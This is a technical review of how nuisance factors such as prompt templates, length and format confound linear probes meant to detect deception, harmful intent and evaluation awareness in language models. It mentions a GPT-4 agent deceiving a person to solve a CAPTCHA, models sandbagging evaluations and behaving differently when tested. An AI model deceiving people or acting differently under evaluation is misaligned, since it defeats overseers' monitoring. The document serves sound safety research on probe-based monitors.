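# Nuisance factors in linear probes for deception, harmful intent and evaluation awareness

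## Linear probes and the batch-effect problem

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input and scores some property of the text, such as whether a statement is false or a request is harmful. Researchers fit probes to labelled examples, and a probe can do well on those examples for the wrong reason. If every harmful request in a dataset comes from one collection and every harmless request from another, a probe that has learned only the difference between the two collections will appear to detect harm. Biologists who measure gene expression face the same problem when they process samples in separate groups, and they call it a batch effect.

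### How a probe is made

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is several thousand numbers long in the larger models. To build a probe, a researcher runs labelled prompts through the model and saves the activation at a chosen layer and token for each prompt. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage by AI models, defines the standard linear probe as a logistic regression on the activations at a single layer and token.

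Researchers have to judge which layer and token to probe. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied simple true and false statements about cities, translations and number sizes. They swapped activations between a true and a false version of the same prompt, one layer and token at a time, to see which swaps changed whether the model labelled the statement true or false. For LLaMA-2-13B, this led them to layer 15 and the punctuation mark at the end of the sentence, where the model appears to summarise the whole statement.

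The next step is to fit the probe, often with logistic regression, which searches for a weight vector w and a constant c such that w·h + c is high for activations h from one class and low for the other. The alternative is to average the activations of each class and subtract one average from the other, which requires no search.

w = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average activation of the positive class (say, lies) and μ₋ that of the negative class. This w is called a difference-of-means direction, and w·h is the score. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses both kinds of probe as baselines for detecting deception. The two directions can be rather different. Marks and Tegmark explain that logistic regression tilts away from other features that overlap with the target feature. This helps it classify data similar to its training set but can make it a worse estimate of the feature's direction.

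Either kind can succeed only if the model represents the property along a direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives one plausible account of how this happens for truth. It describes a one-layer toy model trained on text in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts. Over a longer period of training, it learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions of the text that followed.

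The usual score for a trained probe is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negatives above positives. AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still perform badly at the threshold in use.

Developers want probes for properties that a model's output may not reveal. They hope, for example, that the activations represent a statement as false even while the model asserts it. Marks and Tegmark recall a GPT-4 agent that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by pretending to have a vision impairment. The agent's private notes revealed the plan, but a probe would be meant for cases without such notes. A probe for harmful intent could flag a request before the model answers it, with little extra computation, since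 the model computes the activations anyway. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examines detectors of this sort. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters because a test is a poor guide to ordinary use if the model behaves differently during it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments showing that models can strategically underperform on evaluations.

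### The processing day

A laboratory might measure the activity of 20,000 genes in blood from fifty patients and fifty healthy volunteers, processing all the patient samples on Monday and all the volunteer samples on Tuesday. If the room is warmer on Tuesday and a technician has opened a new lot of reagent, thousands of measurements will shift a little. A classifier will then separate patients from volunteers almost perfectly, whether or not the disease affects any of the genes. Testing the classifier on held-out samples won't reveal the problem, because those samples were also processed on Monday for patients and Tuesday for volunteers.

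Buhule, Minster and colleagues (2014) ran into a similar problem in *Stratified randomization controls better for batch effects in 450K methylation analysis*. They compared chemical marks on the DNA of 46 obese and 46 lean Samoan men, using chips that hold twelve samples each. In the first study, they put the two groups on separate chips, and 25,650 of roughly 470,000 sites appeared to differ. The team distrusted the result, so they ran a second study on 92 men from the same population, balanced obese and lean men on every chip, and found no sites that differed. The second set of men was slightly younger, but the team thought the age difference was unlikely to explain the change in results. Price and Robinson (2018), in *Adjusting for Batch Effects in DNA Methylation Microarray Data, a Lesson Learned*, recount a published comparison of gene expression between two ethnic groups in which most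 of the European data dated from two years before the Asian data.

In a probing study, the prompt corresponds to the blood sample, the activation to the gene measurements, and the label (lie or truth, harmful or harmless, test or ordinary use) to the diagnosis. Several factors can play the role of the processing day. One is the source of the examples, since a researcher may draw harmful prompts from a safety benchmark and harmless ones from a set of everyday instructions written by different people with different habits. Length is another, if lies in the data run longer than honest answers. So is topic, if the harmful prompts concern weapons and the harmless ones cooking. Token position can also be a factor, if researchers take activations early in the text for one class and late for the other. Even single words can dominate, as in LLaMA-2-7B, the smallest model that Marks and Tegmark studied,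 where comparisons of two numbers clustered by features such as whether they contained the token "eighty".

Of the counterparts to batch effects in probe data, the template around the text is perhaps the easiest to overlook. In the basic form of the dataset that von Klinski and colleagues built, every truthful answer follows a system prompt (the standing instructions at the head of a conversation) that asks for a helpful assistant, and every false answer follows one that asks for a persona such as a flat-earther. The system prompt alone therefore predicts the label perfectly. One published probe reached an AUROC of 0.862 on these data with Llama 3.3 70B, but its AUROC fell to 0.438 when the team put both kinds of answer under the same persona prompt. The system prompt may not explain the whole drop, because under a flat-earther's instructions the truthful answer is also less likely and less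 obedient than the false one. Even so, the first score could not show that the probe detected deception, since a probe that detected only the system prompt could have scored just as well. System prompts also matter beyond this dataset. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) traced about 71 percent of the variance in performance among 2,000 deception probes to them.

All of these are nuisance factors, which are properties of an example that affect the activations but that the probe is not supposed to measure. When a nuisance factor and the label occur together, they are confounded, and a probe can score well by detecting the factor.

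The comparison with genomics has limits. The day a sample is processed has nothing to do with the disease, whereas format and topic are part of the text, so we should expect a language model to represent them. Whether topic is a nuisance also depends on the probe's purpose. It is a useful signal for a probe meant to flag any mention of explosives, but a nuisance for one meant to distinguish a chemistry student from a bomb-maker. Probe builders can also easily rewrite a prompt in another format, whereas a biologist cannot go back and process Tuesday's samples on Monday.

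### A model of confounding

Sankaran (2025), in *Managing Batch Effects in Biological Data*, sets out a standard model in which each measurement is the sum of an overall average, the effect of the biology, a shift that belongs to the batch, and noise. Without the constant, and with one label and one nuisance factor, it becomes

h = βy + γb + noise

where h is the activation, y is the label (1 or 0) and b is the nuisance factor (also 1 or 0, for instance one template or the other). The coefficient β is the amount by which the label moves the activation, and γ is the amount by which the nuisance factor moves it. For a full activation, h, β and γ are vectors. The equation is a simplification. It supposes that the factor shifts both classes equally, while Sankaran's version also lets each batch stretch or shrink the noise.

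The equation shows what a difference-of-means probe picks up. Write p₁ for the share of positive examples with b = 1, and p₀ for the share of negative examples with b = 1. Then, apart from sampling error,

μ₊ − μ₋ = β + γ(p₁ − p₀)

In a crossed design, every value of the nuisance factor occurs with every label. If the proportions also match, so that p₁ = p₀, the design is balanced, the second term is zero and the direction is β alone. In partly confounded data, all the combinations may still occur, but in unequal proportions, so the direction includes part of γ. In fully confounded data, b always equals y, so the difference is β + γ, and more data of the same kind cannot separate the two. *Empirical Bayes accomodation of batch-effects in microarray data* notes that correction methods likewise need samples from each biological group in every batch.

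A single activation value can separate the two classes almost perfectly even when the label has no effect on it. Suppose β = 0, γ = 3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If b always equals y, positive examples centre on 3 and negative examples on 0. The gap between a random positive and a random negative then has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the probability that this gap exceeds zero, which is Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.98, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. More generally, if b = 1 for a fraction p₁ of positives and p₀ of negatives, the AUROC is about 0.5 + 0.483(p₁ − p₀).

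| Design | Positives with b = 1 | Negatives with b = 1 | AUROC when β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced crossed | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Partly confounded | 75% | 25% | 0.74 |
| Partly confounded | 90% | 10% | 0.89 |
| Fully confounded | 100% | 0% | 0.98 |

Most of the published probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested had AUROCs close to 0.89, between 0.86 and 0.94, on the data where the system prompt gave away the label. A probe can score in this range with no signal at all, though a few of these held up well under a shared prompt.

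Even in a balanced design, the nuisance factor can make the classes harder to separate. With β = 1 and no nuisance effect, ranking examples by h gives an AUROC of 0.76. With γ = 3 in a balanced crossed design, the AUROC drops to 0.65 because the factor obscures a real difference. A full activation has thousands of dimensions, so a probe trained on it can often use a direction along which the factor has little effect.

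Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014), in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, ran a similar exercise on realistic data. They split gene-expression samples from a clinical trial at random into two groups, so that no gene truly differed between them, and added an artificial batch effect at four levels of confounding. Then they trained four kinds of classifier. The error rate on independent data was always close to 50 percent. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data as a test, gave roughly the same error rate when batch and group were unrelated. Its estimates became more optimistic as the confounding grew, falling to zero error under full confounding.

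In their simulations with genuine group differences, however, cross-validation showed no discernible bias when there was no confounding or an intermediate amount. So a modest imbalance does not necessarily ruin a study of a strong effect. Soneson and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold for non-biological data too, and the arithmetic above supports this because it does not depend on anything specific to genes. But their independent data contained no batch effect. It would be worse if a probe were used on data where the nuisance factor goes with the opposite label, which may happen in practice. In the worked example, this would reduce the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.02.

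### Three claims behind one accuracy figure

People cite a probe's accuracy to support three claims. The weakest is that the property is decodable, meaning that some classifier can recover the label from the activations in this dataset. A stronger claim is that the probe detects the property itself rather than something correlated with it. The third is that the model uses the property to produce its output. In the worked example, the label is decodable at 0.98, but the other two claims are false because the label does not affect the activation.

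Even a claim that a property is decodable needs a baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews studies in which probes extracted much information from networks with randomised weights. He also describes a control by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who trained the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracted the resulting accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. A large gap suggests that the probe has not just memorised its training set, and linear probes tend to show one. The control does not detect confounding, because random labels remove the correlation with the template as well as the correlation with truth, so a probe that detects only the template also shows a large gap.

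To find out whether a probe detects the label or a suspected nuisance factor, one has to change how the two are correlated. Marks and Tegmark did this for the probability of the text. They trained probes on passages with no factual content, labelled only by whether the last token was the most likely continuation or the 100th most likely. These probes classified true and false Spanish–English translations accurately, because probability and truth correlate at 0.95 in that dataset. Testing on the translations alone could have led someone to mistake them for truth probes, but they did worse than chance on datasets where improbable statements tend to be true.

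To show that the model uses the property, researchers need to intervene on its activations. Marks and Tegmark added a probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model moved towards calling them true, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is the model's confidence in true statements. For probes trained on city statements in LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic-regression direction 0.13, although the two were about equally accurate as classifiers. Surprisingly, the difference-of-means direction from the passages without factual content scored 0.70. This may be because probability and truth are closely linked in the test statements, but the paper leaves the question open. The older studies that Belinkov surveys also have mixed results. One group improved a model's grammatical agreement by using a probe to adjust its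 activations. Another removed properties that probes had decoded well and found that language modelling did not necessarily suffer much.

The evidence a developer needs depends on the probe's purpose. Explaining a model's behaviour, or changing it by steering along a direction, requires evidence that the model uses the property. Monitoring doesn't require that evidence, but the probe must detect deception rather than the template in the conversations where it will run.

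## Auditing a dataset before training a probe

An audit checks whether a dataset can support the claim a probe builder wants to make. Much of the work needs only the text and the labels, so it takes little compute. The audit starts with the claim, which should name the property, the kind of text and the comparison. "The probe detects deception" is too vague to audit. A better claim is that, in customer-service conversations, the probe gives higher scores to answers that contradict the facts in the model's briefing than to answers that agree with them. With a claim this specific, the builder can decide which differences between the two classes are a problem.

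### Sorting the factors that vary with the label

The builder then lists whatever differs between the positive and negative examples, such as source, length, layout, vocabulary or language. Each difference is an artefact of how the data was collected, a consequence of the label, or legitimate evidence for it.

An artefact exists only because of how somebody assembled the data. *Rift* (2026), which looks for signs of deception in activations, compares honest prompts with prompts that tell the model to play a role and lie. The lying prompts are longer because they contain the roleplay instruction, but lying doesn't require a longer prompt.

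Some nuisance factors are consequences of the labelled behaviour itself. In *RogueAI* (2026), a dialogue game in which a player questions AI agents, the deceptive agent tended to give shorter answers, hedge more often and ask the player three times as many questions. These habits seem to be part of how it deceived. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of hallucination detectors, found, however, that incorrect answers tend to be longer than correct ones.

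A multiple-choice layout is legitimate evidence that a prompt is a test, since many tests use this format and a human reader would draw the same conclusion.

To tell artefacts from evidence, the builder can imagine changing only the feature and estimate how likely the label is to change. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) calls this likelihood the feature's probability of necessity. Replacing the director's name in a film review doesn't alter the sentiment, so a classifier should ignore the name. Removing "not" often reverses the meaning, so a classifier has to use the word, even though the word alone doesn't settle the label. For a benchmark layout, the answer depends on what the label "test" means. Retyping the question as a casual message doesn't change the label if "test" means that the text came from a benchmark, but it may well change the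 label if "test" means that a careful reader would suspect a test.

Removing a factor from the dataset changes what the probe measures, unless the factor is an artefact of how the data was collected. In the formula for a difference-of-means direction, β + γ(p₁ − p₀), the second term comes from a factor, such as short answers, that is more common in one class. This term is contamination if the imbalance comes from data collection. But if lying made the answers shorter, the term is part of lying's effect on the activations, and subtracting it leaves only the effect that doesn't come through length. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, call this overcontrol bias, though they note that the adjustment can be appropriate if the narrower effect is the target. Similarly, evaluation-awareness data without the benchmark layout can only show whether a model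 recognises tests that lack that layout, which is a different question, though it may be worth answering.

Joshi and colleagues tested how erasing a feature from a classifier's representations affects its accuracy. The classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another. Erasing "!!", an artefact they had planted in the training data, barely affected accuracy. Erasing the overlap in wording between the two sentences, which is partly real evidence, caused a large drop in accuracy on the group of examples most affected.

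Holding a consequence fixed can reverse a comparison. Cinelli and colleagues note that infants of smokers die more often than infants of non-smokers overall, but less often among infants of low birth weight. A plausible reason is that low-weight infants of non-smokers must have some other cause for their low weight, such as malnutrition, which also raises their risk of death. Keeping only lies and truths of equal length could cause the same problem in a dataset. If lies are usually short, the remaining truths will be unusually short for truths, perhaps because they answer very easy questions.

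Some factors belong to more than one group. In lie-detection data, the length of the prompt may be an artefact while the length of the answer is a consequence. *Rift* controlled for prompt length by padding 20 honest prompts with neutral filler until they had as many tokens as the lying ones. Its measure, which reflects how many dimensions a prompt's activations occupy, was 1.49 times as high for lies before padding and 1.33 times as high afterwards, when it still separated honest from lying prompts perfectly. Length therefore explained about a third of the excess in this small experiment. The paper attributes the rest to deception, but it could also come from the lying prompts' roleplay instruction, which the padded prompts still lacked.

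### Surface baselines

A surface baseline is a classifier trained only on the text's words, length or layout, not on the model's activations. The builder should fit at least three. The first uses only the number of tokens. The second uses a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs but not the word order. The third uses layout features, such as line breaks, lists, answer letters and the presence of a system prompt.

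Logistic regression is enough for all of these. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a popular fake-news dataset, gives two good reasons to keep the classifier simple. Logistic regression assigns one weight to each word, so an auditor can see which words matter. And if it scores almost perfectly, a high score on the dataset isn't evidence of sophisticated inference. A naive Bayes classifier, which *False Sense of Security* used on harmful prompts, serves much the same purpose.

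Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, fitted these baselines to stages_oversight, a dataset of 400 prompts labelled "testing" or "deployment" that several groups have used to score evaluation-awareness probes. A bag-of-words classifier with 725 features reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts, and length alone gave 0.595. Over twenty shuffles of the labels, the word classifier averaged about 0.515, so the fitting procedure was not producing high scores by itself. Noël also kept prompts with identical text on the same side of each split, so that no test prompt had also appeared in training. There were only five repeats, and this precaution lowered the AUROC from 0.994 to 0.993.

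The baseline's weights show which words produced its score of 0.993. Words such as "choice", "choices" and "would" predicted a test, while "write", "message" and "de" predicted ordinary use. The tests in this dataset are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the ordinary prompts are real user requests. "Choice" is arguably legitimate evidence of a test, but "de" is more likely an artefact, perhaps of requests in French or Spanish, since people write tests in those languages too. The baseline cannot separate legitimate evidence from artefacts, so the probe's builder still has to judge which words are which.

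Noël found the same bag-of-words score, 0.993, on a dataset of harmful and harmless instructions that researchers use to study refusal. Length was a bigger problem there, with an AUROC of 0.799.

High text-only scores are common in other safety datasets. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), single words and word pairs gave AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak data. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports 0.84 to 0.97 from the text of the responses. Its activation probes scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher for Gemma-3-12B and 0.03 to 0.08 higher for Llama-3.1-8B. But in *The Point of No Return* (2026), word-based classifiers stayed near chance at predicting when a model's reasoning commits to deceiving someone, while activations helped predict it.

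A baseline can also look weak because it had too little data. The toxicity baseline in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* scored 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples and 0.836 with 500. A low text-only score on a few hundred prompts is only weak evidence that the text doesn't reveal the labels. To compare a baseline with a probe, the builder should train both on the same examples. The stages_oversight result doesn't meet this condition, because the word classifier was trained on labels from that dataset and the published probes were not. Noël therefore treats the classifier's score of 0.993 as a fact about the dataset and does not conclude that text classifiers beat the probes.

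### Scores without the concept

Surface baselines show how well surface features of the text predict the label. The builder also needs a null score, the score the probing procedure would get if the concept played no part. This score can be well above chance.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, took their null score from random labels. For probes that identify parts of speech, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising words. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe was 97.2 percent accurate on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The network's 0.1-point advantage on the real task is no reason to prefer it, since it could learn almost any labelling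 of the words.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks, which give each word one random tag, can be rather trivial and look little like natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on control tasks fell substantially when the representations came from a randomised model, so these tasks measure the representation as well as the probe.

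When each label belongs to a whole prompt, as in deception data, the closest equivalent is to shuffle the labels among the prompts. Like any random-label control, this does not detect confounding, so a surface baseline is also needed. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used both a shuffled-label control and a text-only classifier. The probes consistently beat the shuffled-label control, which stayed near chance, but for some combinations of model and layer they did not beat the text-only classifier.

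Many evaluation-awareness probes need a different null, because researchers build them from one small set of paired prompts and score them on another. Noël keeps the prompts, the averaging over tokens and the choice of layers, and randomly swaps which member of each pair counts as the positive example:

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two versions of prompt i, and n is the number of pairs. With the real labels, every sᵢ is +1. Setting each sᵢ to +1 or −1 at random instead gives a content-free direction, which is built the same way but has no consistent meaning.

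The published scores come from Archit Manek's work on four Qwen2.5 models. Each score is the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so a direction that ranks the classes backwards can score as high as one that ranks them correctly. Manek's released code contains two prompt layouts, with no record of which one produced the published scores, so Noël tested both. Across the eight combinations of model and layout, content-free directions reached 70 to 116 percent of the published score. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while content-free directions averaged 0.220 with one layout and 0.203 with the other.

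Noël then required a score to exceed this floor by two standard deviations. One of the four models passed with one layout and two different models passed with the other, so none passed with both. In a separate count covering evaluation awareness and refusal, only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept passed. These results show that scores like these often cannot distinguish a real direction from one with no content, but they do not show that the directions are empty.

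Part of the reason is that the classes in these datasets differ in so many ways. For a random direction, the expected squared separation between the classes is roughly

|δ|² / tr(Σ)

where δ is the difference between the class averages and tr(Σ) is the total variance within the classes. If the classes differed along just one typical direction, this ratio would be about one over the number of dimensions, which is tiny. Noël measured ratios 100 to 1,000 times larger. At a single layer, arbitrary directions had an average AUROC of 0.599.

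Taking the best layer raises the floor further, because it gives the direction many chances to score well by luck. Suppose a content-free direction has an AUROC that varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each layer. The median distance from 0.5 is 0.067 at one layer, 0.183 for the best of ten independent layers, and 0.228 for the best of thirty, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.73. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so a real model offers fewer independent chances than it has layers, but the floor still rises. Choosing the layer on separate examples won't necessarily help, because a direction that happens to line up with the multiple-choice format at layer 12 will probably do so again on any examples that share the format. The fair comparison for a best-layer score is the best-layer score of content-free directions.

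Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, report that their probes had AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models, while random directions scored near 0.5 at each layer. But a random direction is as likely to rank the classes backwards as forwards, so the scores of many such directions average about 0.5 even if most of them are far from it. A better comparison for the probes' best-layer AUROCs would be the score of each random direction at its own best layer. An audit should also cover the test set. In this study, the 16 pairs of prompts used to build each probe match in style, length and topic, but the test compares real user conversations with items from an honesty benchmark, and these can differ in all three.

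### Probing the input embedding

Another check that takes little compute is to train the probe on the input embedding, the vector the model looks up for each token before its first layer. The model has not yet combined words with each other, so if the probe does well, it can predict the label from the words alone.

Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 1B to tell positive adjectives from negative ones in fixed templates. No sentiment word appeared in both the training and test sets, but the probe was still 100 percent accurate at the embedding layer, because words like "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar embeddings. A bag-of-words baseline could have missed this shortcut, since it treats those words as unrelated.

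Leung then made the label depend on the adjective and a negation together, so that "not terrible" was positive and "not wonderful" negative. Neither word alone predicts the label. Probe accuracy was 50 percent, or chance, at the embedding and rose to 100 percent by layer 8, so in this second task the model had to compute something before a linear probe could read the label. The shuffled-label control could not have distinguished the two tasks, because both probes scored well above it.

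Many probes read the last token of the prompt, which is often a fixed marker from the chat template. Its embedding is the same for every prompt, so a probe trained on that embedding scores at chance even if the wording differs between the classes. Averaging the embeddings over all the tokens avoids this. The first few layers are also worth checking. In Nemotron3-49B, one of the six models that Heidari and colleagues studied, the last-token probe had an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers and stayed around chance after that. This pattern would fit a probe that reads shallow features of the prompt, although the middle layers also separated the classes when the team averaged the probe's score over all tokens.

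A dataset can contain artefacts even if probe accuracy rises over the layers. Word order and template structure can be artefacts, and a model also has to combine tokens to represent them.

### Could rely and does rely

A strong surface baseline shows that a probe could reach its score from surface cues. Testing whether the probe uses those cues requires examples in which the cue and the label do not match.

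In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) built such examples for a different property, the kind of help a request calls for. Their probes predicted whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in an external system. The team used the same 1,600 requests to train probes on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and to train three text-only baselines. They then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. In one, the user says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a live inventory search, but the answer is in the request.

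| Classifier | Main test (920 requests) | Misleading wording (220 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Words and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |
| Activation probes (range over four models) | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |

A request counts as correct only if all three predictions are right, so random guessing would score 12.5 percent. The probes beat the baselines by about 20 points or more on the misleading requests, which is good evidence that the probes use information the baselines miss. The main test alone left reasonable doubt about whether the probes were just detecting words, because the baselines scored within about 10 points of them.

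Still, the probes lost 30 to 34 points, so misleading wording affected them too. Choo and colleagues do not rule out every stylistic shortcut, and they call the set a targeted stress test because language models wrote and screened the requests. A result about tool use also does not carry over to deception or evaluation awareness. If someone building a probe for either property finds a strong surface baseline, they need a similar set of misleading examples for that property.

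## Prompt format in probes for evaluation awareness

Benchmark items tend to follow a fixed template, often multiple choice, while most users type conversational requests. A probe for evaluation awareness can therefore score well by detecting the template. Early studies did little to check for this, and later studies that changed the format or wording of the prompts got very different results with much the same method.

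### Early results and a disagreement about scale

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from pairs of contrasting prompts. In the set they relied on most, both prompts in a pair ask whether the model knows it is being evaluated, but one ends with the letter for yes and the other with the letter for no. The probe is the difference-of-means direction between activations at those letters. They then scored the 400 prompts of stages_oversight, the dataset of synthetic test questions and real user requests, by projecting each token's activation onto this direction and averaging over the prompt.

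The probe's AUROC was highest at layer 23 of 80, where it reached 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness rather than just exploiting spurious correlations. These checks are too weak to support that conclusion, because neither surface baseline uses the prompts' words, and a bag-of-words classifier separates the same prompts almost perfectly.

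The probe used no labels from this dataset, so its score shows that a direction built from yes-or-no answers about testing captures some difference between test questions and user requests, but that difference may be structural. When the team read the highest- and lowest-scoring prompts, they found that those the probe classed as tests often contained more formatting. It also misclassified some real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems.

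Nguyen and colleagues also ran the probe on four datasets for studying deception. It classified 37 percent of the prompts in one dataset as tests, and 81, 94 and 100 percent in the others. The researchers suggest that such evaluations may already seem artificial to models. But if the probe responds to structure, these percentages may partly reflect how structured each dataset is. The dataset with the lowest percentage has short entries that resemble real situations.

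Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the same method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They scored each model by how far its best layer's AUROC was from 0.5, and reported that the score rises with model size along a power law. They left out the Qwen models, whose scores did not follow this pattern, and cited reports that Qwen had seen some benchmarks in training. On GPT-OSS-20B, the score also depended on the chat template (the markup that separates the user's turn from the model's). The default template gave a substantially higher score than the two others they tried, which they attribute to the developer's tuning of the default template.

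*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found no consistent scaling law for evaluation awareness in 11 models from three families. In the Gemma 2 family, the best-layer AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose to 0.792 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and partly recovered in the two larger models. The best layer also moved from late in the smaller models to early in the larger ones. To check whether the models had memorised the benchmark, Manek gave them the first 60 percent of each question to complete. The completions overlapped little with the real endings in any family.

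### Crossing context with format

Neither study's results show whether its probes detected a prompt's context (test or ordinary use) or its format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the two separately, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The test items in benchmark format came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, standard benchmarks of knowledge, science and arithmetic. The conversational user requests were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The user requests in benchmark format were ShareGPT messages that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as multiple-choice questions or word problems without mentioning a test. The conversational test items were the first turn of each dialogue in MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversations.

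A probe could have used length to tell benchmark items from ShareGPT messages, since their median lengths were 248 and 113 characters. Devbunova divided the benchmark items into 30 length ranges and drew as many ShareGPT messages as benchmark items from each, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. Devbunova matched only these two sets for length. The rewritten requests were slightly longer and the MuTual openings shorter.

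The standard probe is a logistic regression on the last token's activation, trained to distinguish benchmark items from conversational user requests. The paired probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt, with format no longer correlated with the label, and Devbunova tested it on a held-out fifth of the data. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24. Results at the other layers were similar.

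| Prompts | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, conversational | MuTual, first turn | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use, conversational | ShareGPT, first turn | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use, benchmark format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

In both new cells, the standard probe classified prompts by their format. It classed almost none of the user requests as evaluation when they were rewritten in an academic tone without a template, so formal language alone was not enough. In the first round of rewrites, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes included the answer with the question. With those answers left in, the probe classed only 55 to 70 percent of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation, so the answers had masked part of the format effect.

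The activations may still contain information about context despite the zero for conversational test items. Suppose an evaluation context adds c to a prompt's score and benchmark format adds f. The standard probe trains on prompts that score 0 and prompts that score c + f, so its threshold lies near (c + f)/2. A user request rewritten in benchmark format scores f, and a conversational test item scores c. If f is clearly larger than c, the rewritten request scores above the threshold and the test item scores below it. The result therefore shows that format affects the score more than context does along this direction, but c could still be well above zero. Devbunova doesn't claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

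The 94.5 percent are errors only if "test" refers to where a prompt came from. If it means that a reader would suspect a test, the label may be correct for a question reformatted with four answer options. The experiment does show that the probe does not identify a prompt's true origin or purpose.

Nguyen and colleagues used a somewhat different probe, which they trained on yes-or-no answers and used benchmark items only to test. But their test set links format to context in the same way, so a high score on it has the same ambiguity.

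The paired probe's evaluation class consists of three benchmarks and MuTual, and its ordinary-use class consists of ShareGPT prompts, either as users typed them or as DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them. The probe could therefore have classified all four cells correctly by recognising ShareGPT's typical subject matter or the style of each source, without using any information about whether a prompt was a test. The held-out prompts come from the same sources, so accuracy on them can't rule this out.

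The conversational test items are the weakest part of the design. They all come from one dataset, MuTual, and the opening line of a dialogue, without its task, gives a reader little reason to suspect a test. Devbunova describes this cell as an approximation. The paired probe classes all these lines as evaluation, but it is more likely detecting MuTual, or very short prompts, than a sense of being tested. It classed none of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation. Many of those prompts read like real harmful requests, so the model may not take them for tests, but the result gives no evidence that paired training generalises to new sources.

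In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave Devbunova's prompts to open models and asked the models which prompts were tests. The best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct scored 0.508, down from 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts. Format thus distorts the models' stated judgements too.

Nayan and colleagues are more optimistic about probes in the same study. They trained logistic regressions on stages_oversight and tested them on rewritten versions of held-out prompts. The AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, although the rewriting cut Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's own accuracy from 0.575 to 0.338. They interpret this as evidence of a signal that does not depend on format. But they trained these probes on a dataset whose wording reveals the label, and a rewrite can change a prompt's phrasing while keeping its subject matter. Training the probes on the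 two-by-two data would have been a harder test.

### Thirty-six framings of the same tasks

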